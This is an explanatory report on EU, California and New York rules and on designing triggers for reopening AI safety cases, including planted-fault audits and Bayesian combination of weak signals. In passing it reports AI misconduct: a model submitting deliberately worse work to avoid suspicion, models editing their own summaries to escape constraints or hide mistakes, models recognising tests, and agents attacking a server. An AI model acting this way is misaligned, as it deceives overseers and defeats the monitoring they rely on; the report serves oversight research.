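For general-purpose models, the detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

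Commitment 9 of the Code requires a company to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must give the incident's start and end dates, the harm, the victim or affected group, and the chain of events that led to the incident. It must also identify the model, describe the evidence of the model's involvement, and explain how the company responded.

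The reporting deadline depends on the harm. The company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to start this period. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

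The form lets a company give approximate dates, name a group instead of one victim, and record what it doesn't yet know, so a developer could probably use it to describe several months of a model's flattery. But the developer would first need a serious harm to report. Ten thousand slightly worse decisions a week do not obviously qualify, and nobody would know which users had made them.

The company's report on a serious incident must also include patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, if they seem connected with the incident. The company may combine several similar incidents in one report, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but each must already be serious.

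Commitment 9 is of some use before an incident because it requires signatories to track relevant information in advance and keep it for at least five years. According to the Code's preamble, companies may otherwise lose or overwrite such records before they learn that anything happened. The records would be valuable to anyone investigating concealed or delayed harm.

### Grounds that need no incident

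Before releasing a model covered by the Code, a company must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, which amounts to a safety case. The company must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Suppose a company argues that its model does not sabotage research, because its audits and monitoring would have caught any sabotage. It might list three conditions that would defeat the argument: reviewers find fewer than 40 per cent of planted faults, the model starts to recognise most tests as tests, or customers give it tools that it did not have during the audit. The next section discusses how to choose such figures. A company could also write a condition too vague ever to apply, such as "a significant increase in risk", which leaves open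 how much added risk would justify reopening the case.

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds. The table pairs each with an invented finding that might qualify, and none of these findings involves an injured person.

| Example ground in Measure 7.6 | A finding that might qualify |
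|---|---|
| A condition that the company listed under Measure 7.2 has occurred | Reviewers find 30 per cent of planted faults, when the company's argument needed at least 40 |
| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what its tools and access let it do) have changed materially, or will | An update raises the share of flattering answers from 5 to 8 per cent |
| The model's use, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially, or will | Customers begin to give the model a shared file of notes, and the audit never tested it with one |
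| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | An engineer finds a dangerous gap in the model's code just before a hospital starts to use it |
| Tests have lost their validity, testing methods have improved materially, or the assessment looks materially inaccurate for another reason | Researchers discover that the model recognised nine tests out of ten |

If the model always had a propensity that nobody noticed before release, that propensity has not changed, and the company could argue that the ground about changed propensities does not apply. The company would still have to ask whether its original assessment was materially inaccurate, and an undetected tendency to sabotage research would surely make it so.

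For concealed behaviour, the most useful ground is doubt about the external validity of tests, which the Code's glossary describes as the quality that lets test results represent a model's behaviour outside the test. A company that learns its model can tell tests from ordinary use has reason to doubt that validity, even if the model passed every test. The list also includes improved methods, so a new audit technique that finds many more planted faults could require a company to reassess a model it has no other reason to suspect.

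An update requires the company to redo its full risk assessment, except for the parts that still hold. It must identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, Measure 4.2 requires it to act before going further, which can mean anything from restricting the model's use to recalling it. The Code therefore treats reopening a case and withdrawing a model as separate steps.

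These rules leave the company a good deal of discretion. It initially decides what counts as "reasonable grounds" and what is material. If it changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before it releases the change. Otherwise, it must finish within a reasonable time. The company faces a ten-day deadline after a death, but no fixed deadline after discovering that an important audit doesn't work.

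This discretion is limited because a company must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It may skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. It may also skip the update if, for every risk the company has identified, the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an already accepted model.

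The exemption for unchanged models is a weak point, because a company that measures propensities badly will not see them change. Another is that the six-month rule may stop applying to a model that millions of people still use once the company releases a more capable one, at about the time when delayed harm would start to appear. The general duty under Measure 7.6 continues, but someone then has to notice the grounds for an update.

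The Code requires two other checks even when no incident has occurred. Companies must run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which they might define by elapsed time, computing power or the number of people with access. If the results are worrying, the company may have to do a full assessment. Companies must also review their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, safeguards have become materially less effective.

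### What monitoring has to gather

A company will seldom have grounds to doubt its safety case unless someone is collecting the evidence. Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's text requires monitoring after release to gather information about a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects, with the stated purpose, among others, of showing whether the Model Report needs an update. As written, this requirement is broad enough to cover diffuse and delayed harm as well as accidents.

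The Code gives 11 examples of suitable methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, logs that protect users' privacy, studies with outside researchers, and monitoring of written reasoning that outsiders cannot see. A company must take the list into account but does not have to use everything on it. The list does not mention planting faults to learn how much the monitoring misses, or comparing users with similar people who don't use the model. A company could collect user ratings, which favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o, and claim to have monitored the model's effects, though the AI Office might not accept that as adequate.

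Measure 3.5 does more for outside researchers by requiring a company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, that version's written reasoning, if any, and a version with the fewest safeguards. This would give them more than the ordinary chat window that worked poorly in AuditBench. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days. The duty does not apply to models that the company classes as similarly safe or safer.

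The Code is also limited to systemic risks. Every signatory must consider four of them: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sabotage by a misaligned model would fit under loss of control. Flattery is harder to classify, because the Code describes harmful manipulation as strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. An assistant that agrees with everybody isn't obviously acting strategically.

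Signatories must also consider other possible risks, and the Code's examples include public mental health. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can flatter people, so flattery may not qualify. The AI Office could reply that signatories agreed to read the Code in light of its purpose and recognised the role of precaution where data are poor. Both readings are plausible. A developer that wants its safety case to cover flattery should include a claim about it without waiting for a ruling.

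### California and New York

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the four kinds of critical safety incident defined in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Three involve harm: access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring.

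A model's deception of its developer can count as an incident even if no one is injured. An analysis for the California State Assembly also lists it without requiring injury. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) compared the incident definitions in SB 53 and the AI Act and found that deception of the developer was the only trigger that works without confirmed harm.

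Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) reports that, under California's SB 53, a model's deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk to count. The thresholds for catastrophe are high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) lists evading the control of its developer or user as one way a model could contribute to such a catastrophe.

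The deception must also happen outside any evaluation designed to bring it out. This exclusion is sensible because companies might run fewer tests for deception if they had to report every positive result. But a developer is most likely to learn from those tests that its model conceals things, and the model could deceive its auditors repeatedly in them without causing a reportable incident.

Deception during ordinary work, or in a test not designed to elicit it, could still count. Claude Mythos Preview once submitted a worse solution in a test of research ability because its best ones looked suspicious. If that test was not designed to elicit deception, the exclusion for tests that are would not apply. But it is doubtful that this behaviour subverted Anthropic's controls or showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

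Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review these reports and may review reports from the public, according to the legal database CounselStack. It also produces an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. However, reviewing a report is not the same as reassessing the model.

Some duties under California law apply without an incident. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, developers must publish a new transparency report before they release a substantially modified model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither duty addresses a model that stays on sale unchanged while doubts about its original tests accumulate.

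New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how an amendment, Senate Bill 8828, aligned it with California's law. The version the governor signed in December 2025 gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, or a reasonable belief that one had occurred. California allows 15 days and requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still* (2025). For concealed behaviour, the reasonable-belief standard matters more than the shorter deadline, because the evidence will seldom be conclusive.

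The final act keeps the 72-hour rule but omits third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Audits might have produced grounds for reopening a safety case without an incident, so omitting them probably matters more here than keeping the 72-hour rule.

### Adding small incidents together

Gomez and colleagues found that each incident is assessed separately under both the AI Act and SB 53. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. DORA's thresholds include 100,000 affected clients and a financial impact above €100,000.

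Suppose a fault in an AI model costs 300 customers €500 each. Each loss is far below €100,000, but together they total €150,000. A regulator who adds them up would see one large incident rather than 300 trivial ones.

Such a rule would help with the missing security checks, because engineers can compare the flawed programs and trace them to the same omission. It would help much less with flattery, because users do not report the individual bad decisions that would have to be added up.

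Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a standing condition, a continuing low-level harm across a large population with no clear beginning or end. Incident rules handle it badly because counting the harm as an incident would keep the rule permanently triggered, making the trigger meaningless, while not counting it would mean nobody acts. They propose that developers track the rate of harm and report when it rises past a set tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI's figures on signs of psychosis and Anthropic's figures on "disempowerment potential", for example, overlap but are not comparable.

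The idea is promising, but a tolerance based only on change would accept whatever harm the model was already doing when measurement began. A model that had heavily flattered people since its release would look stable. A safety case therefore needs a limit on the level of harmful behaviour as well as on its growth.

Gomez and colleagues also tried out eight criteria on ten cases, and their results show how difficult it is to judge combined harm. They escalated five cases, including psychological harm from chatbots, which they assessed as a cluster. They attribute the cluster's escalation to its severity, for which the criteria required at least level 4 out of 5. But they also report that the cluster scored 3 in several categories of harm and reached 4 in none, and they had no rule for combining the scores. The exercise covered only ten cases and left much room for judgement, so it cannot show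 how often the current rules miss serious problems. But anyone can confirm from the laws themselves that they lack an aggregation rule.

### What developers have committed to

Anthropic has published dated risk reports, so outsiders can see when its judgement changed. In August 2026 it raised its rating of misalignment risk and gave greater uncertainty as the main reason. Such doubt weakens the argument that a model is safe without showing that it is unsafe, and it should be enough on its own to reopen a safety case.

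Anthropic has disclosed failures in its safeguards, such as the error that exposed Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the scoring software. Publishing such errors lets reviewers ask which parts of a developer's safety argument depended on the faulty process.

OpenAI requires safety reviews and has promised tests for sycophancy before launch, and its Preparedness Framework excludes slow harm that can still be remedied. These commitments do little if researchers discover, once a model is already on sale, that one of its launch tests was invalid.

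Google DeepMind has its own Frontier Safety Framework, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all signed the European Code. If their own policies omit a reason to reassess a model, Measure 7.6 of the Code may still provide it for any model with systemic risk that they sell in the EU. Customers elsewhere would often benefit too, because developers tend to sell the same models in many countries.

California requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a company's promise can become a legal duty. If a developer wrote that it would reassess a model whenever reviewers found fewer than 40 per cent of planted faults, it could break the law by ignoring such a result. Enforceability makes precise triggers for reassessment more valuable to the public, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to remove them.

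*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing for stronger national rules, but its objection applies especially to misalignment that causes no visible accident, because journalists would have little to report and enforcement would depend mostly on whistleblowers.

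### Who can require a review

In each of these systems, the developer usually decides first whether there are grounds for a review. The table shows what a public authority can do if it disagrees.

| Rules | Who first decides whether grounds exist | What an authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | The company | The Commission can demand information, obtain access to the model or order a recall |
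| California's SB 53 | The developer | The state reviews incident reports, and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| A developer's own policy, where no law enforces it | The developer | Nothing under the policy itself |

The penalty figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The penalties are small for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, the threshold for a large developer in both states.

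The Code partly separates the people who judge risk from the people who sell the model. Under Measure 8.1, the executives who manage a model's risks may also run research or products. A company can satisfy the measure by making a different executive, who must not run research or products, responsible for monitoring how they manage the risks, and having a board committee oversee the whole process. The monitoring executive would be a sensible person to call for a reassessment when an audit turns out to be faulty, although the Code does not specifically assign that decision to anyone.

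The Commission's powers are the strongest of these. They took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). To use them, the AI Office has to suspect that something is wrong, and the companies hold most of the evidence. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody in the office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments. Such an office might not know that a new technique had made an old audit obsolete.

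There seems to be no clear public example of a developer reopening an accepted safety case for a model on sale solely because the evidence behind the case had weakened. The closest examples all involved problems that people had observed. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update without counting victims, but it had never tested the update for sycophancy, so it was correcting an omission. OpenAI also paused its long-running model after failures in limited internal use. Anthropic changed its rating in August after harmful actions on the real internet.

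Such a reopening could have happened in Europe without becoming public. Signatories must give the AI Office their full Model Reports and any updates, but they need to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

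## Writing triggers and acting on weak evidence

Under the European Code, a company must state the conditions that would defeat its safety argument, but it chooses the wording, and a vague condition obliges no one to act. In Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises the company for monitoring models after release but calls for more detail about what would make an update necessary.

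### Turning a claim into a trigger

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots and similar systems, recommends that developers specify five things for every condition they monitor: the assumption at stake, the signal that tests it, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and who has authority to decide. A developer who writes triggers for misalignment should also name a source of evidence that it doesn't solely control, because it has an interest in the result. For each claim in the safety case, the steps are then:

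1. Name the assumption on which the claim most depends.
2. Describe an observation that would count against it.
3. Set a threshold for that observation.
4. Choose a source of evidence that the developer doesn't solely control.
5. Set a deadline, and name the person who must decide by then.
6. State what happens if the result crosses the threshold.

Naming the assumption is often the hardest step. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument relied on the assumption that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to cause it.

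The reviewers found counterexamples outside AI. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither accident required stealth. Once a developer writes down a premise like this one, anyone can look for evidence against it.

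The threshold should follow from the claim. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant each week, in about a billion conversations. (All figures for this assistant are invented.) The two main claims in its safety case are that it sabotages users' work in no more than 7.5 conversations per million, and that no more than 5 per cent of its answers about users' plans leave out a serious weakness it could have pointed out.

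The developer supports the first claim with a random sample of a million conversations in which reviewers found no sabotage. By the rule of three, that sample supports a limit of 7.5 per million only if reviewers catch at least 40 per cent of the sabotage they read, so the developer can use 40 per cent as its threshold. An outside auditor could test the reviewers' catch rate every quarter by planting 500 conversations that contain sabotage and keeping the list of them.

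Somebody also has to record all this, because the people who wrote the case may have left by the time a doubt arises. Gohar and colleagues propose a form called the Defeater Card for each possible defeater. It lists the claim affected, the underlying assumptions, the event that would raise the doubt, how the team monitors it, the remaining risk, and who has reviewed it and their expertise.

### Safety cases that change with measurements

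Engineers of cars and aircraft have worked on this problem for longer. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety case" for a case that engineers keep revising while the system is in use. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the case still holds. For example, if the case claims that a car brakes sharply less than once per 1,000 miles, the indicator is the car's rate of sharp braking.

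Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, applied the idea to aircraft that taxi without a pilot. They linked the indicators to the risk assessment behind the safety case so that engineers can use new measurements to revise the estimated risk. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes an approach of this kind that updates a Bayesian prior with counts from operation. The paper's own method uses evidence against a claim to adjust confidence in that claim.

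According to *CUBICS* (2026), monitors typically report only whether a system has violated a constraint, not how confident anyone should be about the chance of failure. A yes-or-no monitor would give the same output for a result just inside the limit as for a perfect one, which discards useful information when the only evidence available is weak.

Indicators can also be wrong. *A Subjective Logic-based method* mentions earlier work with "meta-SPIs", which check the indicators and count as defeaters if they find a problem. Planted faults similarly check whether an AI model's reviewers notice problems.

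In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a dynamic safety case management system for frontier AI. Lee and colleagues build on that idea with a pattern for a model that keeps changing, in which the top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. The developer supports this claim with a controlled update procedure, a comparison showing no statistically significant deterioration from the previous version or an alternative system, indicators that stay within limits the developer declared in advance, and a record of who approved the new case.

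Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual increase in failures. Suppose a model leaves out serious weaknesses in 5 per cent of answers, and each of five updates raises that rate by half a percentage point. With 10,000 answers from each version, none of the five increases would be statistically significant, but the rate would have reached 7.5 per cent. The developer therefore needs the limits declared in advance, and should also compare every version with the one it originally assessed.

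### Six triggers for one assistant

The table applies the procedure to the invented assistant, with one trigger of each of six kinds.

| Kind of trigger | Condition | Source of evidence | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed assumption | Reviewers find fewer than 222 of 500 planted conversations | An outside auditor, who plants them | 14 days | Reopen every claim that relies on the reviewers |
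| Propensity above its limit | 4.6 per cent or more of 10,000 sampled answers leave out a serious weakness | A university team, which scores the sample | 14 days | Reopen the claim and hold back the next update |
| Lost visibility | The assistant recognises more than 30 per cent of tests | An outside evaluator with full access to the model | 30 days | Reopen every claim that relies on those tests |
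| Finding in a similar model | A related model exceeds the 5 per cent limit | Anyone who publishes credible results | 30 days | Reopen the claim and repeat the test on the assistant |
| Expiry date | Nine months have passed since acceptance | The calendar | The date itself | The case lapses unless the developer renews it |
| Several weak signals | The estimated chance of a flaw reaches 20 per cent | A panel with outside members | Seven days | Reopen the whole case |

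The first two thresholds allow for chance. If reviewers found fewer than 222 planted conversations, the 95 per cent confidence interval would include detection rates below 40 per cent. If 4.6 per cent of the sampled answers left out a serious weakness, the interval would extend just above the 5 per cent limit.

The 30 per cent threshold comes from the assistant's results before release, when it left out serious weaknesses in 3.5 per cent of test answers. If it never does this when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *s* of tests, then its rate when it doesn't recognise a test is 3.5 / (1 − *s*) per cent, which reaches 5 per cent when *s* is 0.30. The expiry date is based on when the assistant would reach that threshold. It recognised 12 per cent of tests at acceptance, and the share has been rising by about two percentage points a month across the developer's recent versions,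 so it would reach 30 per cent in nine months.

A failed assumption can reopen a case without any harm or misbehaviour, but this trigger works only for assumptions that somebody wrote down. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether "internal deployment" in the Gemini case meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Outsiders therefore could not have known when the model's use had gone beyond what the case covered. A developer could also reduce the number of triggers by admitting to fewer assumptions, so an outsider should draw up a separate list of them.

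The limit on a propensity is easier to explain because it concerns what the model does, but someone has to justify the number. If every user asks about one plan a week, a 5 per cent limit allows up to five million answers a week that leave out a serious weakness, and only a comparison study could show how much harm those answers do. The developer might also train the assistant on questions like those in the sample, which would improve the score without necessarily improving the assistant's advice on other questions.

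Losing visibility into a model's behaviour should be its own trigger because it can make every other measurement look better. OpenAI now evaluates its models' "monitorability", or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Its September training guidelines also recommend blocking thresholds for models that recognise when they are being tested, according to The Indian Express.

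This trigger could apply to every new release, because more capable models may recognise more tests. A developer could also train a model not to mention that it has recognised a test. The measured share would then fall, but the evaluators would be worse off than before. They should therefore examine the model's internal signals as well as its words. If the developer stops measuring recognition, that should count as crossing the threshold.

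A fault in one model is a reason to look for it in others that the same developer trained in a similar way. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had edited the summaries it used to continue its own work, to disregard its normal constraints. The company found 27 instances. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had also altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes. If a safety case for a third OpenAI model relied on such summaries, these findings would be a good reason to reopen that part of the case.

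OpenAI warned that its reports describe individual instances and do not show how often its models misbehave. Outsiders may find it hard to judge whether two models are similar enough for a finding about one to apply to the other. If every published finding led to a full reassessment of every related model, companies would have a reason to publish less. In the table, a finding about a related model therefore reopens only one claim.

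An expiry date triggers a review even if nobody has noticed a problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case, for a company called RobotCorp, in which the top claim covers the system and its updates for only three months. Barrett and colleagues want developers to justify how long a case is valid. They point out that the Gemini case depended on the model's limited situational awareness, or understanding of its own circumstances, which developers are trying to improve because it makes models more useful. The disadvantage of an expiry date is that staff may put off a doubt that arises in month four until the review in month nine.

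A combination trigger reopens the case when several results, each too weak to reopen it alone, together provide enough evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives examples from robots, such as more frequent human intervention, that can show a shrinking margin of safety even though no single event is a failure. Williams and Scurrell want regulators to add up low-severity signals about AI for the same reason. But someone has to estimate how strong each signal is as evidence, and they can easily count the same evidence twice.

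### Six months without an incident

In the assistant's first month, nothing unusual happens. In the second, the university team finds that the share of answers omitting a serious weakness has risen from 3.5 to 4.2 per cent, still below the trigger.

In the fourth month, an accounting firm checks 200 of the assistant's answers about clients' business plans and finds serious omissions in 14 (7 per cent). Because the sample is small, the true rate could be as low as about 4 per cent. In the sixth month, complaints from users' partners and colleagues rise from 200 a week to 260. Chance alone would not usually produce a rise that large, but a newspaper article about AI flattery might explain it.

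Nobody has reported an incident, and none of the first five triggers applies. The panel considers whether the three signals together suggest that the assistant withholds bad news to please users more often than the safety case allows. Before release, the panel estimated a 2 per cent chance of this flaw. It also judged that each signal would appear within six months with probability 0.30 if the assistant had the flaw and 0.10 if it did not, which makes each signal three times as likely with the flaw as without it.

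If the signals are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

posterior odds = (2 / 98) × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ 0.55, a probability of about 36 per cent

The estimate rises from 2 per cent to about 6 after the first signal, 16 after the second and 36 after the third. It crosses the 20 per cent threshold in the sixth month, so the developer must reopen the case. If there was a 2 per cent chance that anyone would have reported the flaw as an incident, the absence of incidents lowers the estimate only from 36 to 35 per cent.

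Now suppose that all three signals passed through one AI grader. The university team used it to score answers, the accounting firm used a copy that the developer supplied, and the complaints department used it to decide which messages were about flattery. An update in the second month made the grader stricter. The three signals are then really one, and the panel should multiply the odds by three only once:

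posterior odds = (2 / 98) × 3 ≈ 0.061, a probability of about 6 per cent

If the panel has seen all the evidence and still thinks the two explanations equally likely, its estimate should be the average of the two results, about 21 per cent. It can improve that estimate by asking people to reread a few hundred of the answers without the grader. This check would take little effort and could raise or lower the estimate considerably.

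The ratio of three to one is also uncertain. The final estimate would be 14 per cent if each independent signal favoured the flaw by two to one, and 57 per cent if each favoured it by four to one. The developer can estimate the ratio by training some versions of the assistant to have the flaw and comparing how often each signal appears with and without it. The panel should write down its ratios before it sees the results, or it may choose ones that support what it already wants to do.

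It should also choose the indicators beforehand. The calculation assumes that the safety case named only these three for this flaw. If it had named 20 with the same probabilities and 17 had not moved, each of those 17 would count slightly in the assistant's favour, multiplying the odds by 0.70 / 0.90, or 0.78. The estimate would end at about 0.8 per cent, lower than it began. Watching 20 indicators and reporting only the three that moved can therefore make a sound model look dangerous.

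### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the whole safety case has 20 indicators, and the developer checks each one monthly with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A perfectly sound assistant would then produce:

20 × 12 × 0.05 = 12 false alarms a year

If a full reassessment costs $2 million and every alarm triggers one, 12 false alarms a year would waste $24 million. Staff would also be more likely to dismiss a real alarm.

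The developer could cut false alarms to one a year by lowering each check's false-alarm rate to about 0.42 per cent. But a check that had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a certain rise in bad behaviour would then have only about a 44 per cent chance of detecting it.

Repeating the measurement works better. If an indicator raises an alarm, the developer draws a fresh sample and acts only if the second result also crosses the line. With independent samples, the expected number of false alarms falls to:

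20 × 12 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.6 a year

The developer would still detect the same rise 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and would have another chance the next month. The second sample needs different graders, preferably people, because a faulty grader would probably make the same mistake twice.

### Graded responses and the burden of proof

A response that costs little is worth making on weaker evidence. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, *B* the value of finding it now and *C* the cost of looking, looking is worthwhile when:

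*p* × *B* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *B*

Suppose that finding the assistant's flaw now would prevent $10 million of harm. A $2 million reassessment is then worthwhile if the probability that the flaw exists is above 20 per cent, which is where the panel's threshold comes from. A $500,000 check in which people reread answers is worthwhile above 5 per cent. The first signal raised the estimate to about 6 per cent, which was enough to justify that check. A developer that waited until a full reassessment was worthwhile would have acted four months later.

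While reassessing the safety case, the developer could keep the assistant in service but block its use for decisions about large investments and hold back the next update. If the estimate kept rising, the developer could return users to an earlier version. If people reread the answers and found that the grader was wrong, the developer could lift the restrictions one at a time.

OpenAI responded in stages in August 2026. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. Smaller training runs continued so that it could gather evidence about the models' behaviour and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company acted partly on "preliminary evidence" that its forthcoming Astra model might reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. This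 shows that a company can act before it is sure, but a very visible incident, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had also prompted the pause.

If an alert suggests that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the training or testing unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff are therefore expected to pause even if they are still unsure whether the alert is correct. The company estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power used for the activity it covers.

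A released assistant could have a slower version of the same rule. If the developer cannot explain a crossed threshold within 14 days, the safety case is no longer presumed to hold. Two weeks is a reasonable time to investigate a modest rise in flattery, but it would be far too long for an agent that is breaking into a server. If the model is suspected of sabotaging safety research, the developer should immediately stop using its work as evidence in other safety cases, because every week of delay could weaken more of them.

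The burden of proof also affects the thresholds. In the planted-fault test, the safety case requires reviewers to catch at least 40 per cent of sabotage. If the developer must prove that reviewers meet this requirement, the reviewers have to find at least 222 of the 500 planted conversations. If a critic must prove that they fall short, the case is reopened only if they find about 178 or fewer. For any result in between, including exactly 200, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

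The developer should bear the burden of proof here too, as in Buhl and colleagues' account of safety cases, since it chose the claim and can pay for a larger sample if the result is unclear. Industry may resist this. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the draft Code's copyright rules reversed the burden of proof and could stifle innovation. This objection would be stronger here if losing the presumption meant withdrawing the model, but the developer only has to make its argument again.

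### Objections to triggers and to safety cases

The same submission criticized the draft Code's six-monthly assessments as "not risk-based" and predicted that they would divert safety researchers into "producing redundant documentation". It favored updates after major shifts in a model's risk profile instead.

Safety engineers have similar worries about paperwork. After the loss of a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, the official review recommended making safety cases more focused, proportionate and relevant. According to Risktec (2018), a consultancy, the review also proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", as a reminder that they are for managing risk, not assuming safety. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that defects in safety cases can create unwarranted confidence, and says several aviation incidents have been linked in part to such defects.

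But a rule that requires an update only after a major shift in risk depends on somebody noticing the shift, and they may not if the harm is diffuse or concealed. A scheduled review can be short. The developer could repeat the planted-fault test, the test-recognition measurement and the sample of answers, then rewrite only the parts of the case that the results affect. Even a thorough outside review need not be very expensive. Barrett and colleagues' team of six spent about four person-months on the Gemini case, with little help from the company. A company with 100 million weekly users can afford to fund two such reviews a year, which would take eight person-months.

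Broad triggers can make people indifferent to alarms. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre warns in *Safety Performance Indicators* that irrelevant indicators waste effort, draw attention away from real dangers and leave managers "driven by numbers and metrics". The remedy is to have few indicators, each tied to a claim that would fail if the result were bad. A developer could also publish how many alarms each indicator raised in a year and how many revealed a real problem. But it should be slow to drop an indicator that has never raised an alarm, because the danger may be rare.

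The objection that developers will choose thresholds they never expect to cross is harder to answer. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's plan, under which, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company's own councils review and approve the response. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the principle of committing in advance to tie decisions to test results, but expressed hope that OpenAI would lower its thresholds. OpenAI's disclosure policy of September 2026 also relies on internal judgement. Researchers can report misalignment, but senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company says it will work with outsiders to develop more objective criteria for disclosure.

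Outsiders can test a threshold before relying on it. If the developer derived it from the claim, as with the 40 per cent figure, outsiders can repeat the arithmetic. They can also check whether it would have caught past failures. A flattery trigger that would have missed the GPT-4o update of April 2025 has too high a threshold. The developer could also train a version of the model that behaves just badly enough to make the claim false, then check that the trigger fires. These tests make a useless threshold easy to expose, though they don't force a developer to adopt a sensible one.

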